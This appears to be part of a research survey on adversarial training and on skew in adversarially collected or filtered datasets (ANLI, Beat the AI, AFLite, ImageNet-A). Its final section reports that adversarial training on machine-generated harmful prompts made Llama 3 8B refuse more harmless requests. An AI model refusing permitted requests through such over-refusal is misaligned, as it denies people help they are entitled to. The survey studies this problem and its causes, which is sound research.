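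Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, derive this price for linear regression on Gaussian data. The adversarial loss is

(1 − 2/π)σ² + (√(2/π) σ + εP)²

where σ² is the ordinary squared error and P is the quantity in the table's second column. Spurious features add nothing to accuracy in this model, because the core features already contain all the information about the answer. The best predictor for clean data therefore ignores them. Adversarial training accepts a larger σ in exchange for a smaller P. With L1 and L2 attacks, the weight on spurious features grew with the budget. With L∞ attacks, it grew only when the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones. When the researchers then broke the spurious correlations, models that used all the features consistently lost more accuracy than models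 restricted to the core ones.

### Backgrounds in photographs

Moayeri and colleagues looked for the same effect in twenty ResNets adversarially trained on ImageNet, covering two network sizes with five L2 and five L∞ budgets each. In one test, they pasted objects onto new backgrounds from photographs of the same class or from random photographs. Nine of the ten L2-trained networks, but only five of the ten L∞-trained ones, lost more accuracy from random backgrounds than ordinary networks did. A ResNet-50 trained with the largest L2 budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy from random backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version.

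The researchers found a similar result on the Waterbirds data set, where 95% of birds in the training set appear on the matching background, land or water. They retrained only each network's last layer on these pictures. All the L2-trained networks and 60% of the L∞-trained ones had a larger accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds than the ordinary networks.

A third test used ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects taken in people's homes. Adversarially trained networks did worse on it than their lower ImageNet accuracy would predict. This is weaker evidence about backgrounds, because ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and the rotation of the objects.

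A spurious feature can make a network more robust, as long as its correlation with the label holds. In one experiment, researchers tinted CIFAR-10 images red for five classes and green for the other five, with some exceptions, and trained networks on them using standard training. The stronger the correlation between tint and class, the more accurate the networks were on attacked images with the same correlation. The tint raised one colour channel by a quarter of its range, about 64 levels out of 255, so an attacker who could change each value by only a few levels could not remove it.

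The theory assumes that core and spurious features occupy separate parts of the input, which is roughly true of backgrounds but not of an object's colour. It also doesn't explain why some L∞-trained networks relied on backgrounds less than ordinary networks did. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites work on ImageNet finding that reliance on spurious features depends more on the training data than on the training method.

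### When L∞ perturbations reduce spurious reliance

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, offer a possible explanation for the exceptions. In their model, the core feature is noisy, so even the best classifier for clean data relies partly on the spurious feature, and adversarial training could reduce that reliance.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature follows a bell curve centred on yμ₁. The spurious feature is centred on yμ₂ with probability ζ, and on −yμ₂ otherwise. A feature's separability, m, measures how far apart its two clusters are relative to their spread. For a one-dimensional feature with standard deviation σ, m is μ²/σ².

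Ordinary adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes at every step, so Wang and colleagues fit a classifier in two stages, with a single attack on the training data in between:

1. Find the most accurate linear classifier for the clean data.
2. Attack every training input once, using that classifier's weights.
3. Find the most accurate linear classifier for the attacked data, and test it on clean data in which the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time.

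If both features have standard deviation 1 and the spurious one gets r times the weight of the core one, the accuracy on clean data is

Φ( (μ₁ ± rμ₂) / √(1 + r²) )

Φ(s) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution that lies below s. The plus sign applies to inputs whose spurious feature agrees with the label. The minus sign applies to the other inputs, called the minority group.

When μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 2 and ζ = 0.95, the spurious feature is easier to separate and usually right. The best clean classifier has r = 0.89 and gets 28.0% of the minority group right. An L∞ attack with a budget of 0.3 moves both values 0.3 towards the wrong class. This cuts the core feature's average signal by 30%, from 1 to 0.7, but the spurious feature's by only 17%, from 1.8 to 1.5, counting the inputs on which it is wrong. The best classifier for the attacked data therefore has a higher r, 2.11, and its accuracy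 on the minority group falls to 8.4%.

The table shows the same calculation for two other cases and for L2 attacks with a budget √2 times as large, which matches the total size of the change.

| Case | r: clean, L∞, L2 | Minority accuracy: clean, L∞, L2 |
|---|---|---|
| μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 2, ζ = 0.95 | 0.89, 2.11, 2.19 | 28.0%, 8.4%, 8.0% |
| μ₁ = 2, μ₂ = 1, ζ = 0.95 | 0.35, 0.28, 0.38 | 94.1%, 95.1%, 93.5% |
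| μ₁ = 1, μ₂ = 1, ζ = 0.8 | 0.36, 0.27, 0.51 | 72.7%, 75.9%, 67.1% |

In the second and third cases, the L∞ attack removes a larger share of the spurious signal than of the core signal, so L∞ training reduces the spurious feature's weight. The L2 attack uses most of its budget on the feature with the most weight. In all three cases this is the core feature, so L2 training moves weight towards the spurious one.

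Wang and colleagues found the same pattern across a wide range of separabilities, using a much smaller budget of 0.01. L∞ perturbations reduced reliance on the spurious feature when the correlation was moderate, or when it was strong but the core feature was easier to separate. Perturbations under both norms increased that reliance when the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate. Experiments on artificial two-dimensional data, including some that regenerated the attack at every training step, agreed with the theory.

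The worst L∞ perturbation of a linear classifier depends only on the signs of its weights, so if the signs stay the same, the two-stage shortcut still uses the worst L∞ attack on the second classifier. The linearity is a bigger limitation than the shortcut, because a deep network can learn new features while a linear classifier can only reweight the ones it is given. Nobody has measured how separable birds and backgrounds are in networks' representations, so the theory is compatible with the mixed L∞ results on ImageNet but hasn't predicted them.

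### Coarse patterns and fine detail

The size of the perturbation needed to reverse a feature also affects the scale of the patterns that a network uses. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, in which low frequencies describe gradual changes and high frequencies describe fine detail. Natural images vary much more at low frequencies, but a perturbation of a given L2 size can change any frequency by the same amount. That change is larger relative to the natural variation in fine detail, so fine detail is easier to reverse.

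Fine detail can still be useful. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained networks on ImageNet photographs containing only high frequencies. The networks exceeded 50% accuracy, even though the pictures looked almost blank to people. The researchers then compared ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, averaging the results over five levels of severity.

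| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Speckle noise | 70.4% | 81.8% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 68.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Average of all 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on images with noise and several kinds of blur, which mainly affect high frequencies, but reduced it on images with fog or lowered contrast, which mainly affect low frequencies. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the adversarially trained network's bias towards low-frequency information. To test this more directly, they added noise of a fixed size at chosen frequencies. The ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one when the noise was confined to the lowest frequencies,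 but the adversarially trained network did far better with high-frequency noise.

The contrast result is less convincing than the fog result. The adversarially trained network was already nine percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network on clean images. Reduced contrast lowered its accuracy by 10 points from its own clean baseline, compared with 14 for the ordinary network. Fog lowered its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 6 for the ordinary network.

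Frequency doesn't explain everything about fog either. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, and its accuracy in the heaviest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% after ordinary training. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that ordinary networks trained on texture-based tasks use low-frequency cues as shortcuts, and that removing the low frequencies improved performance under fog by up to 40%.

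Attacks on adversarially trained networks also shift towards coarser patterns. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed the higher frequencies from attacked CIFAR-10 images. Ordinary convolutional networks recovered to about 40% accuracy, because the attacks had worked mainly through middle and high frequencies. For adversarially trained networks, low and middle frequencies caused much of the accuracy loss, so filtering out fine detail is unlikely to protect them.

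### Shape and corruption on ImageNet

The pattern is different on photographs larger than CIFAR-10's tiny images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reports that an ordinary vision transformer relied less on high frequencies when trained on ImageNet than when trained on CIFAR-10, but still relied more on middle frequencies than an adversarially trained one did.

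*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compares 48 ResNet-50s that differ only in how they were trained. One test uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bear with the texture of a clock. "Shape bias" is the share of correct answers that name the shape rather than the texture. People score 0.96.

| Training | Clean | Corrupted | Sketches | Shape bias |
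|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.8% | 40.9% | 23.5% | 0.21 |
| L2, budget 0.25 | 74.1% | 42.0% | 25.3% | 0.34 |
| L∞, 1/255 | 72.0% | 38.8% | 24.5% | 0.45 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 63.9% | 33.7% | 21.9% | 0.62 |
| L∞, 8/255 | 54.5% | 28.8% | 18.6% | 0.72 |

Adversarial training clearly moved these networks from texture to shape, as predicted. But it did not produce the large average gain on corrupted ImageNet photographs that it did on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy on the corrupted photographs stayed at 53% or 54% of clean accuracy in all three L∞ rows, about the same as for ordinary training, so it fell as clean accuracy fell. Moayeri and colleagues found the same near-constant ratio. Greater reliance on shape also did not steadily improve recognition of sketches, which have shape but little texture. Small perturbation budgets improved it slightly, and large ones made it worse.

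These averages could hide gains on noise and losses on fog. Yin and colleagues' ImageNet comparison can't show whether they do, because it included networks trained on random noise but no adversarially trained ones.

### Easy and hard classes

Adversarial training also affects classes unequally, even when each has the same number of training images. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and measured each class separately.

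| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Accuracy under PGD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% |

Cats and dogs, the hardest classes to begin with, lost the most clean accuracy and gained the least robustness. Xu and colleagues saw similar gaps with a larger network, L2 attacks and photographs of house numbers.

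Lower average accuracy could widen such gaps by itself, so they looked for a separate cause in a simple Gaussian problem. One class is centred on −2 with standard deviation 1, and a harder class is centred on +2 with standard deviation 2. The most accurate boundary is at −0.34, with errors on 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard one. If an attacker can move every input 1 unit towards the other class, robust training places the boundary as if the centres were at −1 and +1. This moves it to +0.24, closer to the centre of the hard class. Clean errors fall to 1.3% for the easy class and rise to 18.9% for the hard one.

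The boundary moves this way because the easy class is more tightly packed. Once the attack has pushed both classes towards each other, a small shift of the boundary corrects more errors on the easy class than it adds on the hard one. Adversarial training can therefore favour easy classes with little change in the average error, but we can't tell from two bell curves how much of the gap between cats and cars arises this way.

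### Remedies and their costs

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies while further training an already robust network. Reweighting increases the weight on a class's loss when the class has an error well above average. "Remargin" trains such a class against larger perturbations, up to 16/255. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with robustness measured by PGD.

| Method | Average clean | Worst class, clean | Average robust | Worst class, robust |
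|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD training | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| Reweighting | 84.0% | 77.5% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| Remargin | 83.1% | 75.1% | 48.1% | 24.5% |
| Both | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% |

The combination raised the worst class's robust accuracy by 13 percentage points and lowered average clean accuracy by 1.5 points. The gain in average robustness may come partly from the loss function, which resembles that of TRADES. TRADES alone reached 50.7% average robust accuracy, but only 22.4% on its worst class and 80.4% on clean images. On house numbers, the combined method also improved average clean accuracy.

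Reweighting is inherently limited. When the researchers increased the weight on robustness for the class "deer", the network became more stable on deer images but misclassified more of the unaltered ones. Training on larger perturbations of deer images didn't increase these errors.

Most later methods also direct more of the training towards weak classes. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) divides them into methods that weight every class's loss and methods that focus on whichever class is currently worst. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) instead derives a bound on the worst class's robust error and penalises a measure of the table that records which classes the network confuses under attack.

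*GF-Score* (2026) still cites gaps of more than 30 percentage points in robust accuracy between classes, and proposes a way to measure them in a trained network without running attacks. Accuracy on the worst class is hard to measure when there are many classes. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports accuracy on the worst tenth of classes instead.

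## Bias in adversarial data written by people or selected by filters

An algorithm can slightly alter a photograph's pixels without changing its label, but changing one word of a sentence may reverse its meaning. Researchers who want adversarial examples in text therefore often pay people to write them, a method called adversarial data collection, which Redwood used for its injury classifier. Others filter an existing dataset, keeping the examples a model gets wrong. Both methods select inputs based on a particular model's errors, so the data are skewed even when every example is natural and correctly labelled.

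### How adversarial data collection works

Much of this research uses natural language inference. The model reads a passage, called the context, and a short statement, called the hypothesis. It then decides whether the context makes the hypothesis definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected examples in rounds:

1. A paid writer receives a context and one of the three labels, and writes a hypothesis that fits the label.
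2. The current model labels the hypothesis, and the writer sees the probability it gives to each label.
3. If the model gets it right, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
4. If the model gets it wrong, two other people label the example, and a third breaks a tie. The example counts as a confirmed error if they side with the writer.
5. The researchers train a new model on the data collected so far and use it in the next round.

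The test sets contain only confirmed errors, while the training set also includes hypotheses that the model labelled correctly. Three rounds produced about 163,000 training examples. The first round used BERT, a language model from 2018, and the other two used several copies of RoBERTa, a stronger successor. Confirmed errors fell from 18.3% of hypotheses in the first round to 8.1% in the second, and were 8.6% in the third, which used more varied contexts.

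### Where the skew enters

Some of the skew comes from accidents in one model's training. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) had writers ask questions about a passage and mark the answer in the text, keeping only questions that a model got wrong. They collected 12,000 questions each against BERT, RoBERTa and BiDAF, an older, weaker model. By design, BERT answered none of the questions collected against it exactly right. But when the researchers retrained it on the same data from new random starts, it answered 18.9% of the test questions exactly right. The figure for RoBERTa was 16.1%.

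Other weaknesses are common to a whole family of models. In the second round, Nie and colleagues used RoBERTa models trained with different random seeds, so writers could not rely on the quirks of a single model. RoBERTa still scored only 19.3% on that round's test set, well below the 33% expected from guessing, while BERT, trained on nearly the same data, scored 32.6%. On MNLI, an ordinary dataset for the same task, RoBERTa scored 90.9% and BERT 86.3%.

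Writers also favour tricks that work quickly. In a sample of 500 errors from the first round, 38% involved reasoning about numbers, such as working out somebody's age from two dates. By the third round this share had fallen to 17% or less, and tricks based on synonyms and wordplay had become more common. The hypotheses they write contain clues to the label too. A RoBERTa model that saw only the hypotheses scored 42.8% on the third round's test set, compared with 44.4% for one that also read the contexts.

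Discarding easy cases creates another gap. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) warn that keeping only the examples a model gets wrong can leave out skills that the task requires but the model has already mastered. Bartolo and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained RoBERTa on 10,000 questions of each kind and tested it on SQuAD, a collection of ordinary questions. The scores measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, with 100 as a perfect match.

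| Training questions | Score on ordinary questions |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8 |
| Written against BiDAF | 80.0 |
| Written against BERT | 75.1 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 72.1 |

The stronger the model that writers had to beat, the less the questions taught RoBERTa about ordinary ones.

Finally, the method selects for wrong and disputed labels, because a model's correct answer counts as an error when the writer's label is wrong. Suppose writers mislabel 2% of their examples and the model predicts the true label 95% of the time. Then 1,000 examples will produce about 49 real errors and 19 apparent errors caused by bad labels. If the model's accuracy rises to 99%, they will produce about 10 real errors and 20 apparent ones, so two-thirds of the collected examples will be mislabeled.

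Nie and colleagues' data fit this pattern. Checkers failed to confirm 38% of the model's apparent errors in the first round and 51% in each of the later rounds. Checking removes many bad labels, but borderline cases can remain when a few people happen to agree on them.

### A randomised comparison with ordinary data

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested whether adversarial questions make better training data than ordinary ones. Of the study's 984 participants, 741 wrote questions. The researchers randomly assigned these writers to fool BERT, to fool a model called ELECTRA, or to write questions without any model. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and wrote five questions per passage. Everyone received the same base pay, and writers facing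 a model earned a bonus for each question that fooled it.

The writers produced over 150,000 questions. For a fair comparison, the researchers built training sets of equal size. If writers had fooled BERT with, say, three of their five questions about a passage, those three went into one set. Three chosen at random from the same five went into a second set, and three of the ordinary questions about that passage went into a third. This gave three sets of about 11,300 questions each. The same procedure for ELECTRA gave three sets of over 14,500 each.

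The researchers trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each set, with ten runs per experiment. They tested the models on the three adversarial collections of Bartolo and colleagues and on 12 others, which cover material such as news, biomedical text and school textbooks. The table averages the published scores for RoBERTa, trained on the BERT sets. Each figure is the percentage of answers that were exactly right. For the last two columns, training also included 23,100 existing questions.

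| Training questions | Adversarial tests | Other tests | Adversarial tests, existing questions added | Other tests, existing questions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 | 36.9 | 42.2 |
| Random choice from the same writers | 33.5 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Ordinary | 24.3 | 43.9 | 28.7 | 47.7 |

Training on adversarial questions improved RoBERTa's results on adversarial tests but worsened them on the others. The harm was greater for BERT, the model the questions were written against. Training BERT on ordinary questions gave significantly better results on 9 of the 12 other collections, and on six of those the gain exceeded ten percentage points. DROP, whose creators had also collected its questions against a model, was an exception for RoBERTa. On DROP, RoBERTa scored 38.1% after training on the random sample of adversarial questions, compared with 24.4%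 after training on ordinary ones.

The data in the first two rows of the table came from the same writers, working with the same passages for the same pay. Removing the questions that BERT could answer lowered RoBERTa's average on the other tests by 4.6 points and did not raise it on the adversarial ones. Questions that fail to fool a model can therefore still be useful for training.

Writers were randomly assigned to face a model or not, so differences between the groups' questions must come from the model and the bonus. In held-out sets of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so writers had little reason to ask about them.

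### What changes after many rounds

Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round against fixed models. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20 rounds, which was feasible because they used only ten paragraphs. Writers wrote statements that did or did not follow from a paragraph. One group worked without a model, a second wrote against a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third wrote against one that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round, and about 7,000 to 7,700 per group passed the label checks in total.

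The main test used about 1,000 statements on the same ten paragraphs. Researchers familiar with the task wrote them without a model. For the first four rounds, the models trained on ordinary data were the most accurate. By the end, the models trained on data written against the retrained model were more accurate. They reached 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the models trained on ordinary data, which implies about 79% accuracy for those models. People scored 93.2%.

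These results are compatible with the earlier experiment. While the model stays the same, a writer can keep earning bonuses with the same few tricks. Retraining the model on those tricks makes them fail, so writers have to find others, and the combined data gradually cover more of the task. After 20 rounds, the statements written against the retrained model were longer, used more varied wording and contained fewer clues to the label than the ordinary ones. In the first rounds, however, a small set of difficult examples may give a model too little practice on simpler ones.

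Retraining can't be the whole explanation, though, because the data written against the unchanging model also outperformed ordinary data by the end. The number of examples per paragraph may matter too, since each paragraph had about 700, far more than any passage in the earlier experiment.

The two studies also differ in that Wallace and colleagues tested mostly on new statements about familiar paragraphs, while Kaushik and colleagues tested on unfamiliar collections. When Wallace and colleagues tested on two unfamiliar collections, training on any of the three kinds of data left the model's accuracy about the same as before. Their results are therefore evidence that many rounds help a model cover a narrow domain thoroughly, but not that they improve it elsewhere. A direct test of improvement elsewhere would run as many rounds over thousands of passages.

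### Filters that keep the hard examples

A filter can select hard examples without any new writing. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, study one called AFLite, which works as follows:

1. Train a model on a small part of the data and set that part aside. Use the model's last hidden layer to turn every other example into a list of numbers.
2. Split these examples at random, train a simple linear classifier on one part and have it label the rest. Repeat with many different splits.
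3. Give each example a predictability score, the share of these classifiers that labelled it correctly.
4. Remove a batch of the examples with the highest scores, as long as the scores exceed a set threshold.
5. Repeat from step 2 until few examples pass the threshold or the collection reaches a minimum size.

The idea is that an example a simple classifier can reliably label probably contains a superficial clue. On SNLI, another collection for natural language inference, the filter reduced 550,000 training examples to 92,000. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6% when the researchers trained and tested it on filtered data. Trained on a random 92,000 examples, it still reached 88.3%, so the smaller training set explains little of the fall. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, which suggests that the filter removed some examples that were easy even without such a clue.

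A milder version of the filter, which kept 182,000 examples, improved performance on some other tests. HANS is a test in which shared words often suggest the wrong answer. On one of its three kinds of problem, RoBERTa scored 46.3% after training on the filtered set and 28.2% after training on the full one. On most other tests, the two training sets gave similar results.

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, used a stricter filter to build ImageNet-A, the set of difficult photographs on which AdvProp improved accuracy. They gathered photographs from public websites and deleted any that a pair of ResNet-50s classified correctly. Of 81,413 photographs of dragonflies, 8,925 remained. They then limited how often any one misclassification could appear, which left 1,452, and people picked 80 clear ones. The whole set has 7,500 photographs in 200 classes, and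 the researchers estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly.

The photographs in ImageNet-A are unaltered, but as a set they differ greatly from ImageNet. On a standard measure of the distance between two collections of images, ImageNet's validation and test sets are about 1 apart, while ImageNet-A is about 50 from either. Some of that distance may come from the choice of websites rather than the filter.

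Le Bras and colleagues used ImageNet-A to test whether filtered photographs make better training data. A large classifier scored 10.4% when trained on the hardest 40% of ImageNet, compared with 8.5% when trained on a random 40% and 20.6% when trained on the full set. The hard photographs were more useful than an equal number chosen at random, but discarding the easy ones still lowered the score.

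### Why one model's errors misrank others

A test set built from model A's errors measures how often other models repeat those errors. It contains no information about errors they make on inputs that A gets right. In this invented example, each model sees the same 1,000 ordinary inputs:

| Model | Total errors | Errors shared with A | Accuracy on all inputs | Accuracy on A's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
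| A | 100 | 100 | 90% | 0% |
| B | 150 | 60 | 85% | 40% |
| C | 80 | 70 | 92% | 30% |

Model B is the worst of the three but comes first on the selected test. Bowman and Dahl point out that such tests reward developers for making models that are different without being better. For instance, a developer could score higher by not training on the text used to train model A.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how much this matters. They filtered four ordinary test sets with a version of AFLite, using each of 18 models in turn, and tested all 18 on the filtered sets. Stronger filtering models generally produced harder tests. On MNLI, most of the models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored higher than 45%, not far above the 33% expected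 from guessing.

The ranking of the 18 models changed depending on which model filtered the data. When a model was tested on data filtered with its own pretrained version, its rank almost always fell, often by several places, and never rose. On the two common-sense reasoning tests, stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones, but the order also varied.

Some of the reshuffling is probably noise. On the heavily filtered versions of MNLI and SNLI, all 18 scores fell between about 35% and 45%. If such a test had 1,000 examples, chance would typically move a score by about 1.5 points, easily enough to make neighbouring models swap ranks. But noise can't explain why the filtering model itself so consistently fell relative to the others.

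The filters also selected examples that annotators disagreed on. Five people had labelled each example in MNLI and SNLI, and their agreement on the examples that remained after filtering fell as the filtering model got stronger. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that about 20% of examples in several such collections are significantly ambiguous, so a filter could select many of them.

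The same caution applies to ImageNet-A. A new ResNet-50 scored 2.2% on it, a deeper ResNet-152 scored 6.1%, and a small vision transformer scored 19.0%. Ordinary classifiers usually exceed 90% on ImageNet's own photographs of these classes, so the low scores show that very different networks share many weaknesses. But the transformer's lead over the ResNet-50 comes partly from better recognition and partly from the images having been selected to fool a ResNet-50.

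### Prompts written by machines, and refusing too much

Adversarial training of language models requires more prompts than people can easily write, so developers often generate them automatically. Wallace and colleagues argue that automatic methods produce less varied examples than human writers do, because each method focuses on one aspect of text, such as paraphrase or syntax.

Hu and colleagues tried to measure this variety in 2026. They turned each generated prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored pairs of prompts for similarity, with 1 indicating the same meaning. Prompts from the diffusion model behind Distributional Adversarial Training had an average similarity of 0.178, lower than the averages for two common attack algorithms. The diffusion model's prompts also worked on other language models more often, which suggests that they depended less on features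 specific to one model.

The resulting training set has 1,600 prompts but covers only 100 harmful behaviours, so the wording varies much more than the subject matter. Keeping only the most effective prompts also selects for the weaknesses of the model being trained, as a writer's bonus does.

Training on harmful prompts can also cause over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. For example, it may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Skewed data can produce this error. Suppose 300 of the harmful prompts in a training set mention poison, but only 10 of the harmless ones do. Refusing is correct for 97% of the training prompts that mention poison, although most people who ask about poison may be worried about a pet or a houseplant.

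Llama 3 8B answered fewer harmless requests after Distributional Adversarial Training, even though Hu and colleagues penalised changes in its behaviour on ordinary conversations. Such conversations probably include few requests that look harmful but aren't, so the penalty did little to preserve the model's answers to them. The extra variety from the diffusion prompts doesn't seem to have caused the drop, which was just as large without them.

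An obvious remedy is to also collect harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses, but adding too many can create the opposite bias. In the earlier example, the training set contained so many harmless requests mentioning a weapon that the word became a sign that a request was harmless.

### Reducing the skew

The easiest remedy is to mix in ordinary data. When Bartolo and colleagues combined the 10,000 questions written to fool RoBERTa with the full SQuAD training set of about 87,600, RoBERTa scored 86.5 on ordinary questions, compared with 86.3 when trained on SQuAD alone. Its score on questions written to fool it rose from 26.7 to 45.9. Similarly, Nie and colleagues found that a RoBERTa trained only on their adversarial examples scored 86.3% on MNLI, while one also trained on ordinary data scored 91.0%.

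In both cases, though, the ordinary test resembled the ordinary training data. Mixing helped less on the 12 unfamiliar collections of Kaushik and colleagues, which are a harder test. Without the existing questions, RoBERTa averaged 5.9 points lower after training on successful adversarial questions than after training on ordinary ones. Adding the existing questions narrowed the gap only to 5.5 points. When the adversarial questions were chosen at random with failed attempts included, the gap was 1.3 points without the existing questions and 0.7 with them. Keeping the failed attempts therefore helped more than mixing. Importance weighting could in theory correct the remaining skew, but it requires knowing how likely a writer was to think of a particular question, which nobody knows.

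Within a narrow domain, the best evidence supports running more rounds of adversarial data collection. But Wallace and colleagues estimate that an adversarial example costs about twice as much as an ordinary one, and the model also needs retraining after every round.

Selecting examples with several models targets more than one set of weaknesses, provided the models differ enough. Nie and colleagues used random copies of RoBERTa and still collected a test on which RoBERTa did worse than chance. Phang and colleagues suggest combining different types of model, but expect this would still select examples with disputed labels, because every model they used as a filter tended to do so. For those examples, they recommend collecting more human labels and scoring a model on how well it predicts the spread of human answers.

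Bowman and Dahl would rather keep ordinary test sets and make them larger, harder and better labelled. This becomes more expensive as models improve, because detecting a rise in accuracy from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many examples as detecting one from 80% to 81%. They also see a place for adversarial competitions, in which people attack each model separately and the organisers compare how hard it was to find valid errors. This prevents any single model's errors from deciding how the others rank.
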